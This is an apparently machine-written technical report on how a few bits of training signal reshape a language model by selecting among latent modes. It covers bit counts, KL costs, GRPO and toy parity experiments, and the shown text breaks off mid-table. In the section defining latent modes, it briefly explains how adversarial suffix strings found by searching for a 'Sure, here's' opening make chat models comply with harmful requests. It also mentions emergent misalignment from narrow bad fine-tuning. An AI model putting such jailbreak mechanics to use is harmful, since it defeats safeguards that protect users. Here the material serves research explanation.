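# How a few bits of training signal can change a language model's behavior by selecting among modes it already has

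## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the model predicts human-written text well. In post-training, they get it to answer questions, decline some requests, or work through a problem before giving a result. Pretraining takes trillions of words, but a few hundred examples, or a score that records only whether an answer was right or wrong, can be enough to change the model's behavior afterwards. Even a one-sentence instruction, which doesn't change the weights, can alter nearly everything the model writes.

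The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on problems in mathematics, coding and logic (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. Its prompts followed a short template with an instruction to reason first, but neither reward depended on how it reasoned. Over the run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its writing changed in ways the rewards did not specify. Responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The word "wait" became much more common in passages that re-examined earlier steps, and English and Chinese sometimes mixed within one solution.

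Each attempt in R1-Zero's training provided little information, but there were many attempts. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so grading an attempt as correct or incorrect provides at most one bit on average. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. Each grade applied to a whole solution, which could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run, and did not indicate which tokens made the solution correct or incorrect. The puzzle is how such a coarse signal could produce such a specific change in style.

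### Why a pretrained model has many ways to continue

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possibilities as a tree in which many continuations branch off at every point and a single run follows one path. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore produce quite different text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

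A language model trained on text by novelists, chemists, teenagers on forums and people selling shoes can write like one of them at a time, rather than like an average of them all. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the new articles he sampled from the network, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and the other 36% fitted only the third. The output as a whole contradicted itself, much as the encyclopedia did, but each article kept to the beliefs of one kind of author.

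Predictive accuracy alone explains this. If the first few statements of an article look like type A, the best guess for the next is another type-A statement, so a network that tracks the author's type predicts better than one that does not. Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for type-A articles, without further training on type-A beliefs, the network generated type-A statements 89% of the time.

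Web text resembles this encyclopedia but has far more authors, though Andreas warns that real models track their authors less cleanly and sometimes contradict themselves within a document. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the word persona for a character that a model learns to simulate in this way. A persona's traits go together, as they do in a person or a character in a novel. Other regularities in text have little to do with character. For example, a bare answer, a worked solution that ends with a check, and a computer program are all coherent responses to the same arithmetic question.

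### What counts as a latent mode

A latent mode is a coherent way of continuing text that a model can already produce with some probability. For the idea to be testable, the pattern must appear at a measurable rate before training, on a stated kind of prompt. This rate is the mode's weight, and an experimenter can estimate it by drawing a thousand responses from the base model and counting how many show the pattern. The pattern must also persist, so that a response that begins in it tends to stay in it. An experimenter can check this by writing the opening sentence by hand and letting the model continue. Marks and colleagues give an example of persistence from attacks on chat models. Some nonsense strings make a model answer harmful requests, and attackers find them by searching for strings that make the reply open with a phrase like "Sure, here's". After that opening, the model goes on to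 comply.

In symbols, if w(m) is the weight of mode m on a given prompt, then

P(response | prompt) = Σ w(m) × P(response | prompt, m),

where the sum runs over all the modes. Selection is a change that raises the weight w of a mode the model already has. Construction gives the model a behavior that it could not, for practical purposes, produce before, which means adding a term to the sum or rewriting one.

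The words "for practical purposes" matter because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero. If a weight of one in 10³⁰ counted, nearly every behavior would be latent and the claim would be trivial. A sensible minimum is a weight large enough for the behavior to be likely to appear in the number of samples someone could actually draw.

A mode is a pattern in what the model writes, and the model doesn't have to decide on it in advance. Shanahan and colleagues consider a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Those answers narrowed the options without fixing one. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to a mode is a separate question.

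### Ways of changing a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct method. Developers collect prompts together with the responses they want, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. The signal is rich because every token of every example provides information about what to write.

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with complete attempts that the model generates itself, called rollouts. With an outcome reward, a checker scores only the end result, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Process supervision instead scores each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem.

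Suppose a model produces four rollouts for one algebra problem. Three make an error, don't recheck their work and give a wrong answer. The fourth makes the same error but rechecks its work, corrects it and gets the answer right. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. The advantage is +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollout and lowers the probability of those in the other three. GRPO limits the update in two ways. It caps how much any one change can add to the training objective, and it penalizes KL divergence, which here measures how far the new model's probability distribution is from a reference model's.

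Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the phrase that began the recheck receives the same credit as the commas. Over many groups, commas appear about equally often in right and wrong answers, so the updates to their probability largely cancel. If rechecking appears more often in right answers, its updates accumulate, and training can favor it even though rechecking isn't part of the reward. Because the same weights produce the answers to all problems, a habit that becomes more likely on algebra can also become more likely on geometry.

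Now suppose all four rollouts fail. Every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches nothing. Four successes have the same effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the update from a group of G rollouts with k successes is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is

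pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

A group of four is unanimous 32% of the time when the model succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, and 96% of the time when it succeeds on one in a hundred. With sixteen rollouts, the number DeepSeek-AI used, the second figure is still 85%. Unanimous groups are also common outside extreme problems. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight. A single GRPO update can reinforce only what some rollout already contains, which is why the model's starting odds of producing a behavior matter so much.

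Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small add-on. The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and adds two thin matrices, A and B, beside them. A layer that turned an input x into Wx now produces Wx + BAx, and training changes only A and B. This restricts the form a change can take, whatever the training signal. In the standard setup, which *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and developers can add BA to W afterwards. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, while the thinnest possible adapter for it has 8,192. Researchers have trained as few as 13 numbers for an entire model.

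Two other methods do not change the weights. A prompt changes the text that the model continues, for example by adding an instruction, a description of a character or a few worked examples. A steering vector changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) derives such a vector from a pair of contrasting prompts. Another common approach is to average the activations over many texts that show a behavior and subtract the average over texts that do not. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs makes the behavior more likely. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually takes less data than fine-tuning. Andreas's trick of resetting the starting state was an early method similar to steering.

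Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompts and steering vectors as two ways of moving the same odds. In their account,

log odds of a mode, given the prompt = log prior odds + log(P(prompt | mode) / P(prompt | other modes)).

Examples in the prompt act as evidence and add to the second term, while a steering vector shifts the first. Because the two terms add, a slightly longer prompt or a slightly stronger vector can switch a model near even odds from one behavior to another.

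### Information, size and novelty

People who find the effects of thin signals mysterious, and people who dismiss them, often run three quantities together.

The first is the information received. An outcome that has probability p under the model conveys −log₂ p bits. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a success conveys two bits and a failure about 0.4, for an average of about 0.8 bits per attempt.

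The size of a change is how different the visible behavior is afterwards. Response length, accuracy and the rate of harmful answers all measure it. The novelty of a change is how improbable the new behavior was under the model before training, again in bits. A habit that the base model shows once in a thousand responses has a novelty of about ten bits. (The number applies to the habit. The exact wording of any long text is astronomically improbable, and nobody finds that interesting.)

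The size of a change in behavior can differ greatly from its novelty. Suppose a bilingual model answers some prompt in French half the time and in English half the time. Training it to always answer in French changes every word of half its responses, but the novelty is only one bit. Training it to recite a particular random twenty-digit number when someone asks for a password has a novelty of about 66 bits, but the rest of its behavior need hardly change.

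The answer to a well-posed mathematics problem follows from the question, so in the information-theoretic sense the question already contains the answer, but a model may still be unable to work it out. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, therefore distinguish the information available to a model from its ability to use that information. They use the term "dormant capability" for an ability that a model has but does not fully use. A jump in test scores therefore does not by itself show that training supplied knowledge the model lacked.

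### Selection or construction

This report examines the claim that weak training signals can have large effects because they only have to shift weight among modes that pretraining has already built. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this claim about mathematical reasoning in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, where they describe the effect of reinforcement learning as "sparse policy selection, not capability acquisition". Marks and colleagues discuss a version that also covers character and conduct, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of author is writing. This would explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow training on one narrow kind of bad example. They consider the strictest form, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses about the author, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

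The rival claim is that training constructs the new behavior. DeepSeek-AI skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples when training R1-Zero because they expected unrestricted reinforcement learning to bring out "novel reasoning capabilities", and they describe the model as having developed its strategies by itself. Networks with random starting weights, which have no pretrained modes to select, have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, without human games to copy. Reinforcement learning can therefore construct new behavior, but it is disputed how much it does so in a language model already trained on much of the internet. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes the middle position that current methods may mostly "sharpen" what the base model can already do with modest probability, and that finding truly novel behavior would require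 deliberate exploration.

Scores before and after training cannot show whether training selected an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), which calls these two processes elicitation and teaching, points out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score. It is better to test the model before training. If training works by selection, repeated sampling from the base model should produce the behavior, and a prompt or a steering vector will often bring it out without any training. The same reward should also have little effect on a model whose pretraining never included the relevant kind of text.

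The distinction between selection and construction is harder to apply when rounds of training build on each other. Suppose one habit appears in one in a thousand of the base model's responses, a second in one in a thousand of the responses that show the first, and a third in one in a thousand of those that show the second. Three rounds of reinforcement, each making one more habit nearly universal, could then establish a combination that the base model would have produced about once in a billion attempts, a novelty of 30 bits. Each round selects a behavior the model already produces at that point, but the final result is close to construction when measured against the base model.

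## The information argument: what a limited signal bounds and what it leaves free

A pass-or-fail grade carries the most information when the result is hardest to predict. If a model solves a problem with probability p, one grade carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That comes to 1 bit when p is one half, about 0.08 bits when p is 1 in 100, and about 0.011 bits when p is 1 in 1,000. At those last odds a success is worth ten bits, but 999 attempts in 1,000 fail, and a failure that anyone would have predicted carries almost nothing.

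Showing the model the right answer conveys log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the model's pass rate, so the answer carries more information when successes are rarer. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, it carries almost 900 times as much information as a grade. Above one half, a grade carries more information than the answer, but a training run may spend little of its time there. If every tenfold gain in pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, a run that starts at 1 in 100,000 uses four fifths of its computation to reach 1 in 10.

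### The ceiling on what a reward can teach

Longer rollouts don't raise the limit, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a short proof. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it builds each update by multiplying the advantage by a list of changes, one per trainable parameter, that would make the rollout more probable. The list can have billions of entries, but the training software computes it from the model and the model's own text, so only the advantage contains information about what the grader rewards. Calculation can't create information, so the update carries no more bits about the reward than the advantage does, which is about one bit for a pass-or-fail grade.

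The total training signal is small. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. The same count gives at most 5.3 million bits for R1-Zero. Each token of ordinary text carries roughly one bit of new information for a trained language model, so about forty novels would supply as many bits as R1-Zero's training.

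The correctness grades probably carried fewer than 5.3 million bits. If a question has one correct final answer, rollouts that end in the same answer must get the same grade. A group with M different answers can then produce only M + 1 patterns of grades, because either one of the M answers is right or none is. Even if all sixteen rollouts in a group end in different answers, their grades carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. If all of R1-Zero's 332,800 groups had been for questions with one correct answer, the grades would have carried at most 1.4 million bits.

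Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how much information training provides per token. Pretraining provides at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Late in pretraining, when the model can predict most of the text, the figure is nearer 3. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than one bit in total, or under 0.0001 bits per token. If an agent writes a million tokens before anyone grades the task, the information per token is a hundred times lower still. By this estimate, the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

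### What else gets in, and what gets lost

Developers can use richer rewards than pass or fail. A score with three levels carries up to 1.6 bits, and a checker that grades each of a hundred steps could supply a hundred bits. R1-Zero's separate reward for correct tags could add at most one more bit per rollout. Oxford AIGI points out that a 32-bit reward can carry at most 32 bits in theory, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

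An update can also carry information that didn't come from the reward. Suppose a model looks up a password with a tool, repeats it in its answer, and earns a reward of 1. Training then makes that exact string more probable. The reward supplied at most one bit, but the update can carry the whole password, which came from the tool's output. Information in a prompt can enter the update the same way. Thinking Machines' proof limits only what the update reveals about the reward, and it covers only policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict what its environment will do next could extract far more information from each rollout.

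Information is lost just as often. A model learns nothing from a group in which every grade is the same, and even when the grades vary, it may be unable to use the information in them. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) measures this gap between delivered and usable information by the number of extra checks it requires. The number of bits is therefore an upper limit on learning, and models can learn very different amounts in two runs with the same number of bits.

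### How many different models the feedback can produce

If the base model, training algorithm, prompts, tools and random seed are fixed, only the grades can vary. The first rollout is the same in every possible run. Its pass-or-fail grade sends training down one of two branches, and each later grade splits every branch again. After B grades there are at most 2ᴮ possible final models, so ten grades can lead to at most 1,024.

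The seed has to stay fixed because a new one would produce new rollouts and slightly different final weights, for reasons unrelated to the task. But choices that developers make after seeing results do add information. For example, trying 1,024 seeds and keeping the best adds at most ten bits.

Under this bound, no training method can reliably teach a model a random 128-bit password with fewer than 128 pass-or-fail grades, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible passwords and each needs a different final model. But one grade is enough to settle whether a bilingual model always answers in French or always answers in English.

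The 2ᴮ bound limits the number of possible final models, but it doesn't limit how much they differ. One grade allows two final models, whose outputs can differ by a comma or have no sentence in common. The bound can also be very loose. A million wrong guesses at the password, each graded only right or wrong, rule out a million of 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, although a million such grades could in principle distinguish 2^1,000,000 models.

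How many bits does a useful change actually need? Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put upper limits on it for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They first trained a "teacher" with ordinary reinforcement learning, using up to 102,400 graded rollouts in each domain. They then trained a "student", a copy of the base model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the teacher, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. After compression, the whole change took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for writing database queries in the language SQL. The last of these fits in a kilobyte, and it raised accuracy from 4% to 64%. (Part of that jump may be formatting, since the model had to put its query inside particular tags.)

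A short description also limits luck. Only 2ᶜ changes have a description of C bits, which is too few for one of them to fit hundreds of thousands of training problems by chance. Leaving out some small terms, Zhu and colleagues' theorem puts the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on new problems of the same kind at no more than

√(C ln 2 / 2m),

where m is the number of training problems. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems, this comes to about 7.7 percentage points. For SQL, with 2.5 million, it is about 3.3. Counting every term, Zhu and colleagues could guarantee at least 56% on new SQL problems, with 95% confidence.

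These few thousand bits describe the change only to someone who already has the base model, which is the relevant sense of "small". A short new procedure could also easily fit in a kilobyte, so the small size doesn't show that training selected among existing modes.

Oxford AIGI's essay predicts that, because reinforcement learning provides few bits, it will deepen the skills developers train and do little for the rest. The same experiments give mixed evidence on this prediction. The student that Zhu and colleagues trained only on mathematics beat the base model in all three other domains, and on general knowledge its guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's score. But the student trained on SQL had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics about 4 points below the base model's score. A small number of bits can evidently have broad effects, though this depends a good deal on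 which bits they are.

### The price of entering a mode

The other half of the argument concerns the distance between the model before training and the model after it. The KL divergence of a new model Q from a base model P is the average of

log₂(Q(text) / P(text))

over the texts that the new model writes. It is large when the new model often writes things that the base model would hardly ever have written.

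Suppose the base model is a mixture that enters some mode with weight w and otherwise does something else, and that training makes it enter the mode every time. Call the distribution of text within the mode Q. The base model produces any given text at least as often as it enters the mode and then writes that text, so

P(text) ≥ w × Q(text).

The ratio Q(text)/P(text) is therefore at most 1/w for every text. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio over texts drawn from Q, so it is at most log₂(1/w). For a mode of weight 1 in 1,000, that is about 10 bits.

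This inequality does not depend on the length of the text. Suppose the base model usually answers in 200 tokens but has a mode of weight 1 in 1,000 in which it reasons for 10,000. Moving entirely into that mode makes responses fifty times longer but takes at most 10 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per token. Almost all of those bits come from the opening of the response. For example, a base model that rarely answers an English question in French gives the first French word a low probability. After a few French words, it gives more French a high probability, and from then on the old and new models make nearly the same predictions.

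That depends on the model staying in the mode once it enters, and real models sometimes slip out. If the base model, once in French, had a 1% chance of switching back to English at each sentence, then keeping it in French for 500 sentences would take about 7 bits on top of the first 10. If the model were much more likely to slip out, the number of bits needed to keep it in the mode would grow with length and soon exceed the number needed to enter it.

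Selecting a mode that covers many contexts can take far fewer bits than training many separate habits. Suppose a long transcript contains 1,000 questions, and getting a base model to answer the first one in French takes 10 bits of KL divergence. If the model keeps to French once it has started, those 10 bits cover the whole transcript. If it picked a language afresh for every question, answering in French throughout would take 10,000 bits. Separate conversations do start afresh, so their KL divergences add up, but the developers need to specify the change only once. The single choice to answer in French covers a million prompts, whereas specifying a million unrelated passwords takes a million choices.

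Whether training benefits from this depends on the network. If one internal setting governs the language of every answer, a grade on an answer about cooking will also change the language of answers about tax, but if each topic had its own setting, each would need its own grades.

All of these numbers, like novelty itself, are relative to the base model. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes the same kind of measure for any process that produces unlikely results, with a random draw as the baseline. The measurement depends on where that draw comes from. A page of coherent French has a novelty of thousands of bits relative to letters typed at random, but only about ten bits relative to a model that already writes French once in a thousand answers, because pretraining has supplied the rest.

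### The price of making a rare event common

The mixture inequality gives an upper limit on cost for a model with a suitable mode. There is also a lower limit, which holds for any model and any method. Take some property that a text either has or lacks, such as being correct, and suppose training raises its probability from p to q. Sort all possible texts into two piles, with the property and without. Sorting only throws detail away, so the two models must differ at least as much as the sizes of their piles do. The KL divergence is therefore at least

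q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the only way to reach exactly this minimum, which is to raise the probability of every correct text by the same factor and lower that of every incorrect text by another. When the success rate reaches 100%, the result is what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with its wrong answers removed. It requires log₂(1/p) bits and keeps the relative odds of all the right answers.

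Raising an event's probability from 1 in 1,000 to one half takes at least about 4 bits, while raising it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to one half takes at least 499. In the second case, half of the new model's texts are 2⁹⁹⁹ times as likely as before, which contributes 499.5 bits, and the other half are half as likely, which subtracts 0.5. No training method can lower this minimum, but selecting a mode that already has reasonable weight in a mixture would never require so many bits.

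R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The smallest KL divergence of the new model from the old one that could produce this increase is only about 1.4 bits per response on average. Differences in difficulty between the problems could raise that minimum, but the score alone doesn't require the new model to be far from the old one.

Training often changes a model more than its gain in accuracy requires. The network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and the reward doesn't favor keeping a variety of right answers. Dymetman shows this in a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes texts of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a text is correct if its first and last symbols match. The base model is correct 35% of the time, so removing its errors would take a change of 1.5 bits. But the model being trained chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so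 it can't match the last symbol to the first. It can still score well by repeating one symbol. With a weak KL penalty, 97% of its output after training was the single text 000, and with a still weaker penalty, more than 99% was. If the nine correct texts had started out equally likely, always writing one of them would take a change of about 4.7 bits. The extra three bits come from the loss of variety and don't improve accuracy.

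### Cost, feedback and magnitude

KL divergence and feedback are both measured in bits, but they are different quantities. KL divergence compares two models, regardless of how one was turned into the other. Feedback is the information received through the grades. If developers kept two finished models on a disk and let one pass-or-fail grade decide which to release, they would use one bit of feedback, but the released model's KL divergence from the base model could be thousands of bits. Conversely, a grader that tossed a coin for each of a million rollouts would send a million bits, none of them about the task.

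The training setup affects the KL cost too. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with one to three billion parameters drifted further from the base model when their adapters had a higher rank, meaning wider matrices A and B. A wider adapter doesn't make a pass-or-fail grade any more informative. (The runs were short, and the theorem that accompanies them covers a much simplified case.)

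The password and the French habit show how these quantities can differ. Suppose the base model answers an English question in French once in a thousand tries, it has never seen the password, and the grader checks only whether the whole response is right.

| | Always answering in French | Reciting a random 128-bit password |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the base model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2¹²⁸ |
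| KL cost of making it certain | 10 bits | 128 bits |
| Average number of rollouts to the first success | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Average information in those grades | 11 bits | 129 bits |
| Responses that change | nearly all | only replies to the password request |

The password needs only about twelve times as many bits as French, but learning it would take an impossible number of rollouts. Each failed guess carries so little information that collecting 129 bits would take longer than the age of the universe. This is why, in practice, pass-or-fail rewards favor behavior that the base model already shows occasionally. The rate at which they can supply the bits for a rare behavior falls along with its probability.

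After the first success, what decides how far the model moves? Mostly settings that the developers chose in advance. Many reinforcement learning methods aim to maximize the reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible solution, which Dymetman uses throughout, multiplies the base model's probability for each response by

e^(reward/β)

and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose French earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and French starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000. With β at 0.145, its weight rises to one half. With β at 0.072, it rises to 99.9%. The grader's rule is the same in both cases, and its answers are no more informative in the second. A larger step size has a similar effect, and so does going over the same graded rollouts a hundred times. Each can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit, but since the developers settle these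 things without looking at the grades, none of them adds information about what the grader wants.

This formula also describes pure selection when the reward depends only on the mode. Every response within a mode then gets the same multiplier, so the probabilities of the modes change while the relative probabilities of responses within each mode stay the same. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out when such an update follows Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This requires a fixed probability model that includes the signal as a variable, so that only the evidence changes the behavior. Even then, the change in behavior reveals only the relative rewards of responses to a prompt, because adding ten points to every reward would leave the model unchanged. Real training only approximates this update, since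 a gradient step changes parameters that many behaviors share and can alter the text within a mode as well as the probability of entering it.

### Whether a few well-aimed bits explain the efficiency

If reinforcement learning receives so little information, why can it noticeably improve a model within tens or hundreds of steps, when the same number of pretraining steps would do almost nothing?

According to the signal-to-noise argument, counting bits ignores what they are about. Most bits in pretraining concern details such as which synonym an author chose, and nearly all of them are noise for someone who wants a model to solve algebra problems. A grade carries at most one bit, but that bit is about solving the problem. On this view, reinforcement learning moves the model a short distance in a precise direction, and its gains are uneven because developers reward only some tasks. *Reinforcement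 Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) presents a related general framework in which data efficiency depends on which information an agent seeks and keeps, as well as how much.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a more careful version of this argument. They count k × H(p) useful bits from k rollouts of one problem and treat the rest of the text as noise, which cancels over many rollouts as the commas did in the algebra example. A written demonstration has no reward to separate the useful steps from the author's phrasing, so a model that learns from one has to imitate both.

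Each grade also contains noise, which cancels only over many rollouts. Suppose half of a model's rollouts recheck their work, and that rechecking raises the success rate from 25% to 35%. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 330 rollouts. Whether rechecking helps is a question with a one-bit answer, so most of the information in those 330 grades goes into averaging out chance. R1-Zero's training graded 512 rollouts at every step, so it is less surprising that a useful habit could spread quickly.

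The argument also fails to explain why reinforcement learning might work better than fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts, a comparison people often use to support it. Fine-tuning applies a loss to every token, but this adds no token-level information that could get in the way. The model wrote the tokens itself, so the only outside information is that these rollouts passed. For a first update, fine-tuning on successes even gives the same average direction as the simplest policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0, since a reward of 0 removes the failures from the sum. Any advantage for reinforcement learning must therefore come from something else, such as fresh rollouts after each update or GRPO's use of failures.

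Demonstrations written by someone else are a fairer test. Morris and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, allowing only 120 numbers to change. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 95%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 84%. We would expect this gap if demonstrations fill this small capacity with irrelevant detail. The result isn't conclusive, because the demonstrations also differed in style from the model's own writing, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge may change how training behaves.

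Zhu and colleagues' student models separate relevance from scarcity. The student received a signal on every token, so its feedback was as dense as in pretraining, but it was learning to match a teacher that had already mastered the task. On mathematics it earned about 10% more reward than a student of the same size trained directly on pass-or-fail grades for the same number of steps. Across the four domains, leaving out the teacher lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average. So the sparseness of the reward is a handicap after all, and plentiful feedback does better when it is about the right thing. (The teacher's knowledge of the task had itself come from graded rollouts.)

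The signal-to-noise argument can explain why most of the bits are used, but explaining why so few bits are enough also requires assuming that the base model is already close to the behavior that earns the reward.

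## Small models trained from scratch, where the starting odds are known

Anyone can estimate how often an open base model enters a mode by sampling from the model. But few developers publish their pretraining text, so the estimate doesn't show where the mode came from. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the pretraining text themselves and training small models on it from scratch. They know how many modes the text contains and how common each one is, so they can predict what selection alone would do and compare that with what reward does.

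### How reward changes the odds

Suppose a model works through a problem in 10% of its responses, with an 80% chance of success, and guesses in the other 90%, with a 20% chance. Out of 1,000 responses, about 80 with working and 180 guesses will be right. If developers throw away the wrong answers and train the model to imitate the rest, the share of responses with working rises from 10% to 80/260, or about 31%. In general,

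new weight of a mode = old weight × success rate ÷ average success rate.

The odds between two modes are therefore multiplied by the ratio of their success rates, which is four in this example. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the method to partial scores by treating a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of success.

Repeated rounds keep shifting weight only while one mode is less reliable than the other. A second round multiplies the odds by four again only if guesses are still right 20% of the time. A model that learned everything in the filtered data would never guess wrong, so both modes would always succeed and their weights would stop changing.

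The KL-penalized formula from the French example, which multiplies each response's base probability by e^(reward/β), is a gentler version of this rule. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so any reward gained by the move must equal the increase in the KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the short derivation of the formula from this condition. Physicists call the resulting distribution a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

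With a pass-or-fail reward, this formula multiplies the weight of a mode with success rate s by 1 + s(e^(1/β) − 1), before rescaling. In the example above, setting β to 1 multiplies the odds of working by about 1.8. Setting it to 0.1 multiplies them by almost exactly four, as discarding the wrong answers does. Lowering β further cannot raise this factor above four, because the penalty is always measured against the same base model. Without a penalty, and with fixed success rates, a model earns the most reward by always entering its most successful mode. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of variety to the reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts.

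Both rules multiply existing probabilities, so a response with probability zero stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) point out. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, but a very small weight can be nearly as bad. Imitating successes averages the update over the successful attempts alone. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, averages over all attempts, a difference that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) highlights, so its updates shrink when successes are rare. Take a model with two modes, of weights w and 1 − w, whose only adjustable number is the log odds between them. The policy gradient moves those log odds at a rate proportional to

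w(1 − w) × (difference in success rates).

A mode that appears once in 1,000 responses therefore gains about 250 times more slowly than one at even odds.

### A task that only the long mode can solve

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, designed a task in which one mode works and the other can't improve. Each problem is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer is their product, or parity. In a share p of the training texts, the list is followed by its running products, and in the rest it is followed by only the answer. For the list +1, −1, −1, the long text continues with +1, −1, +1 and the short text with a single +1.

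Each running product depends only on the one before it and one more number from the list, so a network learns the long texts quickly. To give the answer directly, it would have to combine the whole list in one step. Even a small network could represent that function, but researchers believe training would need exponentially many examples to find it.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on up to 12.8 million of these texts with lists of 50 numbers. The models learned the long mode but only guessed in the short one. When tokens were sampled according to the model's probabilities, the model wrote out its working with probability p. It was always right when it did and right half the time when it didn't, so its overall accuracy was (1 + p)/2.

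Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, gave a very different result. The output was a single token, right half the time, unless p was above about one third. A short calculation explains the threshold:

- **The first token.** A long text always starts with the first number in the list. A short text starts with the answer, which matches that number half the time and looks like a coin toss to a model that can't compute parity. The model therefore gives the first number a probability of p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. This is more than one half, so greedy decoding always writes it.
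- **The second token.** Half of the short texts start with the other sign, so seeing the first number makes a long text more likely than before. Its probability is now p ÷ (1 + p)/2, or 2p/(1 + p). The probability that the text stops here is (1 − p)/(1 + p).

Greedy decoding continues only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, so p must be above one third. Below that, it copies the first number in the list and stops.

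Now suppose that p is 0.25 and that developers train on the model's own correct responses. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time, so the odds of the long mode double:

| | Weight of the long mode | Odds, long to short | Greedy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward | 0.25 | 1 to 3 | 1 token |
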